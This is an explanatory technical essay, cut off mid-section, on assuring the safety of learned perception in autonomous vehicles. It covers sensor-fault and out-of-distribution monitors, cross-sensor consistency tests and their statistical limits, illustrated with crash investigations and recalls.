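# Safety assurance of machine-learning components in autonomous vehicles: sensor anomaly monitoring and the limits of statistical validation

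## The learned perception component and what must be shown about it

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle whose software steers, brakes and accelerates in place of a human driver. The software must work out what is on the road from raw camera images, radar echoes and distance readings from a lidar, a scanner that bounces laser light off surfaces. Engineers call this step perception. Its output is a list of objects, lanes and free space, and in current vehicles a neural network produces most of it. A neural network is a large mathematical function whose internal numbers come from training on examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Any part of the driving software that is trained on examples is a learned component.

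Safety engineers have long-established methods for arguing that ordinary braking software works. Many of these methods fail for a neural network that recognises pedestrians, and the reasons are easier to follow using an example with one pedestrian.

### From the sensor to the brakes

A car is travelling at 30 mph at dusk when a woman steps out from between two parked vans 25 metres ahead. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides what the car must do next into sensing, understanding, deciding and acting. Roboticists more often call these steps sense, perceive, plan and act.

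Sensing is mostly physics. The camera records a dim patch of dark coat against dark road. The lidar supplies its own light, so dusk makes little difference, and it returns a cluster of points about as tall as a person. The radar measures how fast the cluster is moving. Perception combines these into an estimate such as "pedestrian, 25 metres ahead, crossing at walking pace". Planning predicts where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, detects that the car's path runs through the same spot, and produces a new path, here a straight line with hard braking. Low-level controllers turn that path into brake pressure.

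All of this has to happen quickly. At 30 mph the car covers 13.4 metres a second. If it brakes at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs about 13 metres to stop. That leaves 12 metres, or nine tenths of a second, for everything that must happen before braking begins. If the network takes half a second too long to classify her as a pedestrian, the car reaches her at about 22 mph. A similar incident happened in January 2026, when a child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in front of a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. By Waymo's account, reported in Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch*, the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it struck the child.

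Learning is hardest to avoid in perception, but planning now uses it too. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, a second learned model for unusual scenes (such as a burning vehicle), and a learned decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's own path. A separate onboard layer checks each path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as "AI-based", although it tests paths against fixed physical limits and traffic laws. Training has therefore shaped most of what lies between the sensors and the brake controller in this design, apparently including part of the safeguard. Both documents are Waymo's descriptions of its own product, and they give little detail.

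Some designs map camera pixels to steering commands in a single network, which leaves no list of objects to inspect. Waymo gives this opacity as its reason for not building such a network. The companies' systems may differ less than their marketing implies. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that the part of Waymo's system that handles unusual scenes closely resembles what Tesla and Wayve say they use.

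### No specification to check against

Engineers can write a rule for ordinary software, such as "brake if the gap to the car ahead falls below the stopping distance", split it into smaller requirements, and have someone check line by line that the code meets each one. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, ask what the corresponding statement would be for recognising a pedestrian. It would have to cover, in terms of pixel values, a wheelchair user, a child in a costume, a man pushing a bicycle and a woman half hidden between two vans. *Certified Control* (2021) points out that developers turn to machine learning for perception because nobody can write such a specification, so more thorough documentation won't supply one.

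*Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats the training data as an implicit specification but concedes that it is an imprecise one. Salay and Czarnecki are more critical, since a real specification covers an unlimited range of cases, including ones nobody has met yet, while a training set covers only the cases it contains. Dangerous moments are rare on the road and therefore in the data, and the road environment changes after data collection ends. A good score on the training set does not verify the network, because training consists of adjusting the network until it fits that set.

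Engineers can state some properties of a network exactly, such as robustness to small perturbations, which means that the network's answer should stay the same when a few pixels change slightly. This property is useful, but a network can have it and still be wrong about a woman in a dark coat. More importantly, the network must detect everything that should affect the driving and nothing else, and *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* finds no rigorous language for expressing that requirement.

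Another obstacle is that people can't read a network. Its knowledge is stored in a huge number of numerical weights, and no line in it corresponds to "legs" or "walking". Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure the effect of each obstacle. They went through the 83 software methods listed in the automotive safety standard ISO 26262, counted each highly recommended method twice as much as a recommended one, and calculated how much of the weighted total would still apply.

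| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the software | 50% | 52% |
| A specification exists, but people cannot interpret the software | 26% | 97% |

A perception network has both problems, but the analysis does not score methods against the two combined. Any method that works despite both must also work despite each one alone, so the separate figures imply that at most about a quarter of the verification methods and about half of the testing methods can apply. The exact percentages depend on the authors' judgement of which methods apply. The gap between verification and testing seems more reliable, and it means that the evidence for safety has to come more from running the software than from reading it.

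Pedestrians are the usual example of a human category that is hard to define, but closed lanes and police signals meant for a particular vehicle are about as hard. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November 2026 because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The fault may have been in perception or in planning.

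### What a failure rate measures

Running the software and counting its errors gives a failure rate, which is the expected number of failures per mile, per hour or per decision. The choice of unit makes a large difference. A network that processes ten camera frames a second gets through 1,200 frames in a mile at 30 mph. If it errs on one frame in a million, it errs about once every 830 miles. This figure isn't comparable to the rate for human drivers in the United States, roughly one death per hundred million miles, because most single-frame errors are harmless and are corrected by the next frame. Harmful errors tend to persist across frames, and it is hard to tell from a per-frame rate how often that happens.

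Counting failures also requires being able to recognise them. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) adopts a standard definition of reliability as the probability that a component performs its required functions without failure for a given time in specified environments. For perception, nobody has written a general specification of the required function. Testers instead work scene by scene, with a person marking the pedestrian in a recording, and check whether the network's output agrees with the mark. This method works only for scenes that people have labelled.

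### A fault, a degraded view and a misreading

The car at dusk could fail to detect the woman because a sensor is faulty, because a working sensor has no clear view, or because the network misreads good data. Each cause needs a different remedy.

A sensor fault is a breakdown or misadjustment of the sensor itself. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes the truck maker's recall, late in 2026, of more than 6,000 trucks whose radar software did not save its settings. The software fell back on a default value that put the radar farther to the left than it was, so the truck could brake for a slow vehicle in the next lane. Paccar knew of no injuries and estimated that only 0.1% of the recalled trucks had the defect. These trucks have human drivers and only an automatic emergency brake, but a driverless vehicle with the same wrong setting would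 also misjudge where other vehicles are.

Sensor degradation is a loss of useful signal in a sensor that is working as designed. Low sun, fog and dust can cause it. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone, and in March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), stepped up an investigation that covers about 3.2 million Teslas. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. Tesla had installed a detector for sensor degradation. The detector is a type of monitor, a separate function that watches a component's sensors, inputs, internal states or outputs while the vehicle drives and raises an alarm. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector either missed the poor visibility or gave no alert until immediately before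 impact. The investigation is still open, and Tesla's own analysis concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

The network can also misread data from a healthy sensor. On a March night in 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lamp-lit street in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her. A car at 45 mph covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds, and hard braking would have needed about 30. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains that the software could not label anyone a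 pedestrian away from a crosswalk, so its label for her flipped between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time the label changed, the software treated her as a new object and lost the history of her movement, which it needed to predict her path.

The Tempe crash had causes besides the software's misreading of the pedestrian. Uber's design left emergency braking to the operator rather than the system. She was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. But no check on the sensors would have raised an alarm, because they were working properly. Glare usually leaves a mark on the image, and a misadjusted radar produces clean data that disagree with the camera's, but a misread pedestrian may leave no trace in the data.

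### The stated domain and the training data

The developer of an autonomous vehicle specifies its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and light in which the system is designed to operate. Any claim of safety holds only within the ODD. The training data also have limits, though nobody set them deliberately. An input that differs from those data is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

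The two boundaries don't coincide. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD, while a rare European sign is inside it, but the network may never have learned the rare sign if it appears in only a handful of training images. The network can also fail to learn a well-represented sign because of a problem in training. Hodge and colleagues extend the OOD label to this last case, although the input is familiar and the fault is in the network. The woman at dusk could fall under either of the European cases. If the ODD includes dusk but the developer collected most of its images by day, the car is operating within its ODD with a network that has seen few images like the ones it is receiving.

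### When nobody aboard can take over

How much this matters depends on who is responsible when perception fails. In a driver-assistance system, the software does much of the driving, but a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. FSD (Supervised), the version Tesla sells to car owners, is in this class despite its name. In driverless operation, no person has that duty. Driverless robotaxis are at level 4 on the engineering body SAE's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. According to *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026), a level 4 vehicle must do all the driving within its ODD, respond to its own failures, and reach a minimal risk condition if it meets a situation it can't handle, for instance by pulling over or, in severe cases, stopping in its lane. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk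 Maneuver Capability* (2026) distinguishes a minimal risk condition from a safe state, because a car stopped in a live lane isn't necessarily safe.

A supervising human is a weaker safeguard than the role implies, as the Tempe crash showed. In July 2026, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that drivers in the nine visibility crashes may not have known that the system was impaired or that they needed to intervene (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). In October, a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in California and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. When Digital Trends covered the crash in *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active.

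Even so, an alarm in a supervised car can alert a person. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a few Cybercabs. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel or brake pedal, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). An alarm in a Cybercab is useful only if the software can act on it.

Before such a vehicle carries passengers, its developer needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument must translate a claim about the vehicle, such as that it rarely hits pedestrians, into requirements for the network, such as how far away and how reliably it must detect them. *The missing link* (2021) found that earlier templates for such arguments gave little guidance on how to do this.

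Once the claim about the network is written down, two questions remain. The first is whether the vehicle can detect, while driving, that its perception has become unreliable. The second is whether anyone can show beforehand that this rarely happens. Detection would make the second question less pressing, but it would still need an answer, because a monitor also misses some failures and someone has to measure how often.

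## How monitors detect faulty or degraded sensors

Sensor problems are probably the easiest cause of bad perception to detect while the vehicle is driving, because they usually leave a trace that software can test for. Designers first need a list of what can go wrong with the sensors and how each problem affects the data.

### What goes wrong with each sensor

*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidars and radars by cause: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations such as a lidar scanning fault in fog. Its accompanying toolkit adds these faults to clean recordings, so engineers can test a monitor without breaking sensors. For lidar, the toolkit deletes or dims returns, adds false ones, or shifts the whole point cloud.

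The software also needs the car's position. It works this out partly from a satellite receiver and an inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation, and both devices have their own faults.

| Sensor | Problem | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Cracked lens | Streaks or blurred patches in the same place in every image |
| Camera | Mud, water or ice on the lens | Part of the view disappears or blurs |
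| Camera | Low sun or darkness | Washed-out or black areas with no detail |
| Camera | Lost data | An image that stops partway down |
| Lidar | Failed light detector | Missing points along some scan lines |
| Lidar | Dirty window | Weak or missing returns from one direction |
| Lidar | Fog or smoke | Distant points fade, and false points appear near the car |
| Lidar | Shifted mounting | Every point moves by the same rotation or offset |
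| Radar | Snow or ice on the cover | Weak echoes disappear, so the detection range shrinks |
| Radar | Wrong alignment setting | Vehicles appear in the wrong lane |
| Radar | Signals from other radars, or echoes off guardrails | Noise, and objects that aren't there |
| Satellite receiver | Tall buildings or a tunnel | The position jumps by metres or drops out |
| Inertial sensor | Small constant error | The estimated position drifts farther and farther from the true one |

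A misaligned sensor is hard to detect because its data still look sharp. A lidar that has turned by one degree places a car 50 metres ahead almost 0.9 metres to one side, about a quarter of a lane. According to *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026), developers estimate the alignment between camera and lidar once, before the vehicle drives, and then treat it as constant, although vibration and temperature changes shift it in use.

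Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and worn sensor mountings among the causes of out-of-distribution inputs. The network may perform worse on these inputs than the lost detail alone would explain, because it has rarely or never trained on similar ones.

### How much perception suffers

In *SB-BEVFusion*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) measured how much corrupted sensor data degrades BEVFusion, a well-established network that merges camera and lidar data into a single map seen from above. They added five kinds of corruption at three strengths to 150 recorded scenes, each 20 seconds long. They used the nuScenes detection score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards both finding objects and placing them accurately. On clean data, BEVFusion scored 0.70.

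| Corruption | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar beams removed | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Camera fog | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Motion blur | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Camera and lidar misaligned in space | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Camera and lidar out of step in time | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Among the mild corruptions, misalignment in space did the most harm, even though it leaves each sensor's own data looking normal.

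BEVFusion scored 0.35 in severe fog but 0.54 with no camera images. If the fog was only in the camera images, as the label suggests, a badly fogged camera was worse than no camera, and a monitor that detected the fog and switched the camera off would have improved the result.

Essl and colleagues also trained a modified network to work when either the lidar or the cameras are missing. It scored 0.70 with lidar alone, the same as with both sensors. With cameras alone it scored 0.24, while a competing design scored 0.42. But a network like this can exclude a faulty sensor only if another function has identified which sensor is faulty.

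Making the network itself more robust seems to help less. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) corrupted lidar data in six ways, at the fourth of five severity levels, and adapted two detectors to handle the corrupted data. Their average precision on cars, a detection score out of 100, rose from 61.0 to 64.4 for one detector and from 62.2 to 67.1 for the other. For pedestrians in a different dataset, one detector scored 4.2 before the change and 3.9 after it, so it was nearly useless either way. All these corruptions are artificial, and it is unclear how their severity levels compare with real fog or a broken lidar.

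### Self-tests inside the sensor

The simplest check runs in the sensor's own electronics, which compare internal signals such as temperature, supply voltage and, in a spinning lidar, motor speed with their permitted ranges. The electronics report the result as a status code, which may identify the failed part. The sensor also gives each message a sequence number and a checksum, a short code calculated from the message's contents. A gap in the sequence means that data went missing, and a checksum that doesn't match means that the data changed on the way.

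These tests are fast, but they check only the device and not its view, so a camera with a mud-covered lens can pass all of them. Paccar's misaligned radar might also have passed, since its default setting was presumably within the permitted range.

### Dirt on the lens

A blockage classifier examines the camera image for signs that the lens is blocked. The best-documented case concerns fisheye cameras, the wide-angle cameras around the outside of a car that cover the nearest ten metres or so. *WoodScape* (2019), which presents a public collection of fisheye images, explains that these cameras need a blockage classifier because they are directly exposed to mud and spray, while the front camera sits behind the windshield.

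*SoilingNet* (Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues, 2019) describes a neural network, trained at the parts supplier Valeo, that detects opaque soiling, such as mud, and transparent soiling, such as water, on a camera lens. The two types overlap, since water can also obscure part of an image. When the network detects soiling, it triggers a system that cleans the lens. *Let's Get Dirty* (2019) used a second neural network to generate artificial dirt for more training examples.

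The 2019 work reported high accuracy, but later analysis makes scores on these data hard to trust. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found imprecise labels in the WoodScape soiling data. They also found leakage, where information about the test images gets into the training set and inflates the scores. When they compared methods, networks that marked dirt pixel by pixel did better than networks that classified the image tile by tile.

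Even with better labels, the classifier may mistake a blank wall close to the lens or an unlit field at night for a blocked camera, because it learns what dirt looks like and these scenes can look much the same. Its output also doesn't show whether the dirt matters, since mud that may hide a child on a crosswalk would do little harm if it covered only sky.

### Checks over time

Successive measurements from one sensor should change at a plausible rate. If a car 30 metres ahead vanishes between one frame and the next, or the estimated position jumps by ten metres in a tenth of a second, something has gone wrong. Too little change is also suspicious. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) observes that mud dries quickly and then stays in the same place in the image. While the car is moving, the scene behind a clean lens keeps changing, so a patch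 that stays the same for several seconds is probably on the lens. This test is less useful for detecting water and foam, because they move.

*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) combines two checks for a vehicle that tracks its own position by lidar. The first check uses a neural network trained to reconstruct normal lidar features. Its reconstruction error grows when the data are abnormal, and the monitor raises an alarm once the smoothed error passes a threshold. The second check measures the age of the latest lidar data. Either check can trigger a switch to radar.

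In dense smoke on a P-shaped course, the lidar's position estimate drifted and the reconstruction error triggered the switch. In a smoke-filled round tunnel, the lidar data became too old and the age check triggered the switch. The lidar failed differently in each run, which is a good reason to have both checks, although two runs are limited evidence. The experiment concerned position tracking, so it gives no detection rate for a monitor on an object detector.

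The main weakness of these monitors is detecting slow change. A check that compares each image with those from the previous minute never detects a film of grime that builds up over a month. Comparing each image with a fixed reference from the day the car left the factory avoids this problem, but the threshold must then allow for every normal difference between a bright July noon and a wet November evening, so a lot of grime can go undetected.

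### Checking one sensor against another

A second sensor provides a reference that doesn't depend on the history of the first. Suppose that a camera and a radar both measure the distance to the car ahead. Call the two estimates $d_c$ and $d_r$, and call the usual spread (standard deviation) of their errors $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_r$. The difference between the estimates is the residual. The monitor divides it by the spread that one would expect if both sensors were healthy and their errors unrelated:

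$$T = \frac{|d_c - d_r|}{\sqrt{\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_r^2}}$$

If $T$ exceeds a threshold, for example 3, the monitor raises an alarm.

Suppose the lead car is 40 metres away. The radar measures 40.0 metres, with a spread of 0.4 metres. The camera, mounted 1.4 metres above the road, estimates distance from the angle below the horizontal at which it sees the lead car's tyres meet the road, here 2.0 degrees. This estimate has a spread of 4 metres. If the camera's mounting slips and the camera tips forward by half a degree, the tyres appear higher in the image, the measured angle falls to 1.5 degrees, and the calculated distance rises to 53.3 metres. The residual is then 13.3 metres and the expected spread is 4.02 metres, so $T$ is 3.3 and the monitor raises an alarm.

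If the mounting slips by only a quarter of a degree, the camera's estimate is 45.7 metres, which is nearly six metres too long. $T$ is then 1.4, so there is no alarm. A camera that tips slowly would make errors like this for a long time before the monitor raised an alarm.

Lowering the threshold would catch the smaller slip but cause more false alarms. Even at a threshold of 3, a healthy pair of sensors with normally distributed errors exceeds it about once in 370 comparisons. At ten comparisons a second, that is a false alarm about every 37 seconds.

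Designers can average the residual over several frames instead. Averaging ten independent comparisons would shrink the expected spread to 1.27 metres and raise $T$ for the quarter-degree slip to 4.5. The gain is smaller in practice because many camera errors, such as the one caused by a sloping road, persist from one frame to the next.

The test also assumes that both measurements come from the same car, but in dense traffic the software may pair the camera's measurement of a car with the radar's measurement of a van. The test doesn't show which sensor is wrong either, but comparing both with a third sensor can. If a lidar with a spread of 0.1 metres puts the car at 40.2 metres, it agrees with the radar ($T$ = 0.5) and disagrees with the camera ($T$ = 3.3), so the camera is probably the faulty one.

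The same problem affects monitors built to check alignment. In *Cal or No Cal?*, Tahiraj, Swadiryus and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compare camera and lidar features and classify the pair as calibrated or miscalibrated. They report that this classification is faster to compute and more accurate than earlier methods, which estimate the full correction. But the "miscalibrated" label applies to the pair, so it doesn't identify which sensor moved. *FlowCalib* (2026) points out that recalibration software usually adjusts the lidar data to match the camera, and that this can make things worse if the camera is what moved.

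FlowCalib checks whether a lidar has turned, using only the lidar's own data. When a car drives straight ahead, parked cars and walls should appear to move straight backwards in that data. If they drift off at an angle, the lidar has probably turned. The method reliably detected angular errors on recorded data, according to its developers.

Small drifts in alignment are hard to detect even with two sensors to compare. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* shifted the alignment artificially and checked whether edges in the camera image still lined up with edges in the lidar data. With single frames, the method failed under mild drift. Combining many frames gave a detectable signal when the rotation was severe, but didn't provide a safe rule for deciding when to apply a correction. *RLCNet* (2025) also combines information over time, using a moving average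 to smooth its estimates of lidar, radar and camera alignment. Smoothing reduces noise but delays the response when something knocks a sensor out of place.

### How many faults the tests can identify

With three sensors, pairwise checks can identify one faulty sensor. Computer engineers had already studied whether such checks can identify two, using groups of processors that test each other. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) applies this work to driving. A set of tests is κ-diagnosable if the pattern of passes and failures always identifies every fault when at most κ faults are present.

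In a system with a camera, a lidar and a radar, suppose each pair of sensors has one test. The test always passes when both sensors work, always fails when exactly one is faulty, and can do either when both are faulty. If only the radar is faulty, both radar tests fail and the camera–lidar test passes. If the radar works but the camera and lidar are faulty, both radar tests still fail, and the camera–lidar test passes if those two sensors are wrong in the same way, for instance because both miss the same pedestrian. The two cases can therefore produce the same test results, so κ is 1.

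*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives general conditions on κ, the largest number of simultaneous faults that tests of this type can always identify. With $N$ possible faults, κ can't exceed $(N-1)/2$ or the number of tests that cover the least-tested fault. Another condition concerns how the tests connect the faults. If each sensor has one possible fault, identifying two simultaneous faults takes at least five sensors. With two sensors κ is 0, since a disagreement shows only that at least one of them is wrong.

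Antonante and colleagues tested their method in a simulator on Apollo, the open-source driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo makes separate lists of obstacles from camera, lidar and radar data, then a merged list. For each list, they defined three failures: a missing or invented obstacle, an obstacle more than 2.5 metres out of place, and an obstacle with the wrong label. They compared each of the six possible pairs of lists once for each kind of failure, which gave 18 tests.

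The 2.5-metre limit is fixed and does not adjust for each sensor's spread. This is simpler than the residual test above, but it would work poorly for the camera in that example. A healthy camera with a 4-metre spread would exceed the limit in more than half of all frames.

How many faults these 18 tests can identify depends on how far one trusts them:

| Assumption about each test | κ |
|---|---|
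| Fails whenever anything it covers is faulty | 5 |
| May pass if everything it covers is faulty | 3 |
| May pass if anything it covers is faulty | 0 |

Antonante and colleagues call the last kind of test the easiest to implement in practice. With such tests the guarantee disappears.

They therefore also used probabilities. Each test has some chance of catching each failure and some chance of raising a false alarm, and an algorithm looks for the combination of failures that best explains the test results. The algorithm learned these chances from 1,320 snapshots of ten scenarios, including a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck and an overturned truck across the lane. The simulator supplied the true position of every object.

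On 165 test snapshots, the probabilistic algorithm correctly judged whether a given failure was present 93.3% of the time. A much cruder rule, which ranks the sensors by reliability and marks the less reliable one as faulty whenever two disagree, scored 92.4%. High accuracy is easier to reach when most failures are absent most of the time. The algorithm found only 67% of the failures that occurred, and 85% of those it reported were real. Simply raising an alarm whenever any test failed was better at detecting whether anything was wrong. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the algorithm, which sometimes dismissed a failed test as a false alarm.

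Antonante and colleagues also derived a bound on future mistakes. Let $N_f$ be the number of possible failures, $n$ the number of snapshots and $\bar{h}$ the average number of wrong judgements per snapshot. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected number of wrong judgements per snapshot is at most

$$\bar{h} + N_f\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The bound requires the snapshots to be independent samples of the situations the car will meet. Snapshots taken 0.3 seconds apart in ten scripted scenarios don't meet that requirement, so the bound provides little information about a real road.

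Identifying a fault doesn't show whether it is dangerous. Mislocating a car on the far side of a divided highway matters less than missing a pedestrian directly ahead. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) presents a method that generates plausible versions of the true scene and estimates how much riskier the car's planned path is in them than in the perceived scene. A monitor could use this estimate to rank its alarms.

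### A condition that affects every sensor

Another scenario, which Antonante and colleagues kept out of the training data, shows the value of an additional kind of sensor. When a deer crosses the road, the camera and lidar detectors miss it, but the radar detects it, and the monitor raises an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car is travelling at 8.4 metres per second and would need 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten runs with varied light and weather, the average warning time was 7.5 seconds, and there were no false alarms.

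Partway through the approach, however, the alarm stops because the deer has left the radar's field of view. The camera and lidar detectors both still miss the deer, so their outputs agree and the comparison passes. Antonante and colleagues suggest making the test allow for the fact that an obstacle rarely disappears just because it has moved out of view. This helps only if some sensor detected the obstacle earlier.

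Fog can also make sensors agree when both are degraded. One formula in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* gives the wrong answer in this case because it multiplies the chances that a test overlooks each fault. If the test has a 10% chance of overlooking a camera fault and a 10% chance of overlooking a lidar fault, the formula gives a 1% chance of overlooking both together. When fog hides the same pedestrian from both sensors, the true chance is close to 100%. Antonante and colleagues acknowledge that two detectors can fail in the same way.

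Researchers have been slow to include such conditions in experiments. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) states that existing methods simulate corruption in either the lidar or the camera, whereas severe weather can affect both, and it adds tests with snow, fog and motion blur in both sensors at once. That description of existing work is slightly too broad, because *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) had already tested 13 combinations of camera and lidar corruption, some simultaneous, although for building road maps rather than detecting objects. Both papers measure how well perception performs under corruption, so they don't show how often a cross-check between the sensors would detect it.

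A camera-only vehicle has no second kind of sensor to compare with its cameras. It can still compare images where the cameras' views overlap, which may reveal a dirty lens or a slipped mounting because such problems usually affect one camera at a time. Fog and airborne dust reduce contrast in all the cameras at once. The vehicle then depends on image-quality classifiers and checks over time, and both have difficulty detecting fog that thickens gradually. Tesla's degradation detector, the subject of the NHTSA investigation, has to work under these constraints.

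A camera-only car could check its camera against a detailed map. If the map shows lane markings for the next 150 metres and the camera detects only the nearest 40, visibility has probably dropped, although worn paint or standing water would produce the same reading.

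## How monitors detect inputs unlike the training data

A working camera with a clean lens can capture a sharp image of something absent from the network's training data. The sensor checks all pass, so the vehicle also needs a monitor that compares the image itself with the training data, called an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector.

Nearly all out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors work the same way. The developer chooses a score that should be low for familiar inputs and high for unfamiliar ones, computes it for a large set of familiar inputs, and sets a threshold that only a small share of them, say 1%, exceed. On the road, the monitor scores each new input and raises an alarm if the score is above the threshold. Setting the threshold requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which is useful because nobody can collect examples of everything a car might meet. But choosing a 1% threshold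 only sets how often the monitor raises an alarm on familiar data, and how many unfamiliar inputs exceed that threshold depends on the score the developer chose.

### New conditions and new content

An input can be unfamiliar because conditions differ from those in the training data. If a network trained on daytime images receives a picture of a pedestrian at night, the correct label is still "pedestrian", and the network may still give it. Statisticians call this covariate shift. In the definition Hodge and colleagues use, the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while the relation between an input and its correct label, $p(y|x)$, stays the same.

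New content in an input, such as an overturned truck or an unknown animal, is called semantic shift. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, point out that a network cannot be right about an object that belongs to none of its classes. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, also include in semantic shift familiar objects that have new attributes or interact in unusual ways.

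No sharp boundary separates familiar conditions from changed ones. Guérin and colleagues brightened a standard set of small test images in steps, and the network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It is unclear at which step the images become out-of-distribution (OOD). If a monitor rejected every image at the first step, the network would have classified 80% of the rejected images correctly. An unfamiliar input is therefore not necessarily out-of-model-scope (OMS), which means an input that this particular network gets wrong.

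### Scores from the network's outputs

A network that classifies objects first produces one number per class, called a logit. A larger logit means stronger evidence for that class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest OOD detector looks at the highest of these probabilities and raises an alarm when it is low. The energy score uses the same logits but skips the conversion to probabilities:

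$$E = -\ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The energy is strongly negative when at least one logit is large, so a high energy means the input gave the network little evidence for any class.

Suppose a network knows three classes and receives three objects. The logits here are invented.

| Object | Car logit | Pedestrian logit | Cyclist logit | Highest probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian in clear view | 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.999 | −10.0 |
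| Person pushing a bicycle | 1 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.62 | −9.5 |
| Overturned truck | 3 | −1 | −2 | 0.98 | −3.0 |

For the truck, the three exponentials are 20.09, 0.37 and 0.14, which add up to 20.59. The highest probability is 20.09/20.59, or 0.98, and the energy is −ln 20.59, or −3.0.

If the softmax monitor raises an alarm below 0.9 and the energy monitor raises one above −6, they give different results for two of the three objects. The softmax monitor flags the person pushing a bicycle but not the truck, while the energy monitor flags the truck but not the person.

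The two scores disagree because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 7 to each of the truck's logits would leave its probabilities unchanged but lower its energy from −3.0 to −10.0. The truck's logits provide weak evidence that it is a car and even weaker evidence for the other classes, and softmax turns this into near certainty. The softmax alarm is still useful for the person pushing a bicycle, since the network is undecided between two labels, as Uber's software was in Tempe. Neither score helps if an unfamiliar object produces one very large logit.

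### Scores from the network's internal features

The network reduces the image to a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called features, before it computes the logits. Similar objects tend to have similar features, so a monitor can measure how far a new input's features $f(x)$ lie from those of the training data.

The Mahalanobis distance measures this in units of the normal spread. The developer computes the average features $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and which of them vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest class average:

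$$D(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10. An input 5 units from the average in the first feature has a distance of 5, which is very unusual, while an input 5 units from the average in the second has a distance of 0.5, which is ordinary.

This score assumes that each class forms a single cloud around its average. If pedestrians form one cloud by day and another by night, their average falls in the gap between the clouds, and a strange input that lands there gets a low score. A nearest-neighbour score avoids the problem by measuring the distance to the $k$-th closest training example, $x_{(k)}$:

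$$d_k(x) = \lVert f(x) - f(x_{(k)}) \rVert$$

A value of $k$ above 1 keeps a single odd training image from making other odd images look familiar. However, the vehicle must store the features of many training images and search them for every input.

### Reconstruction error and disagreement

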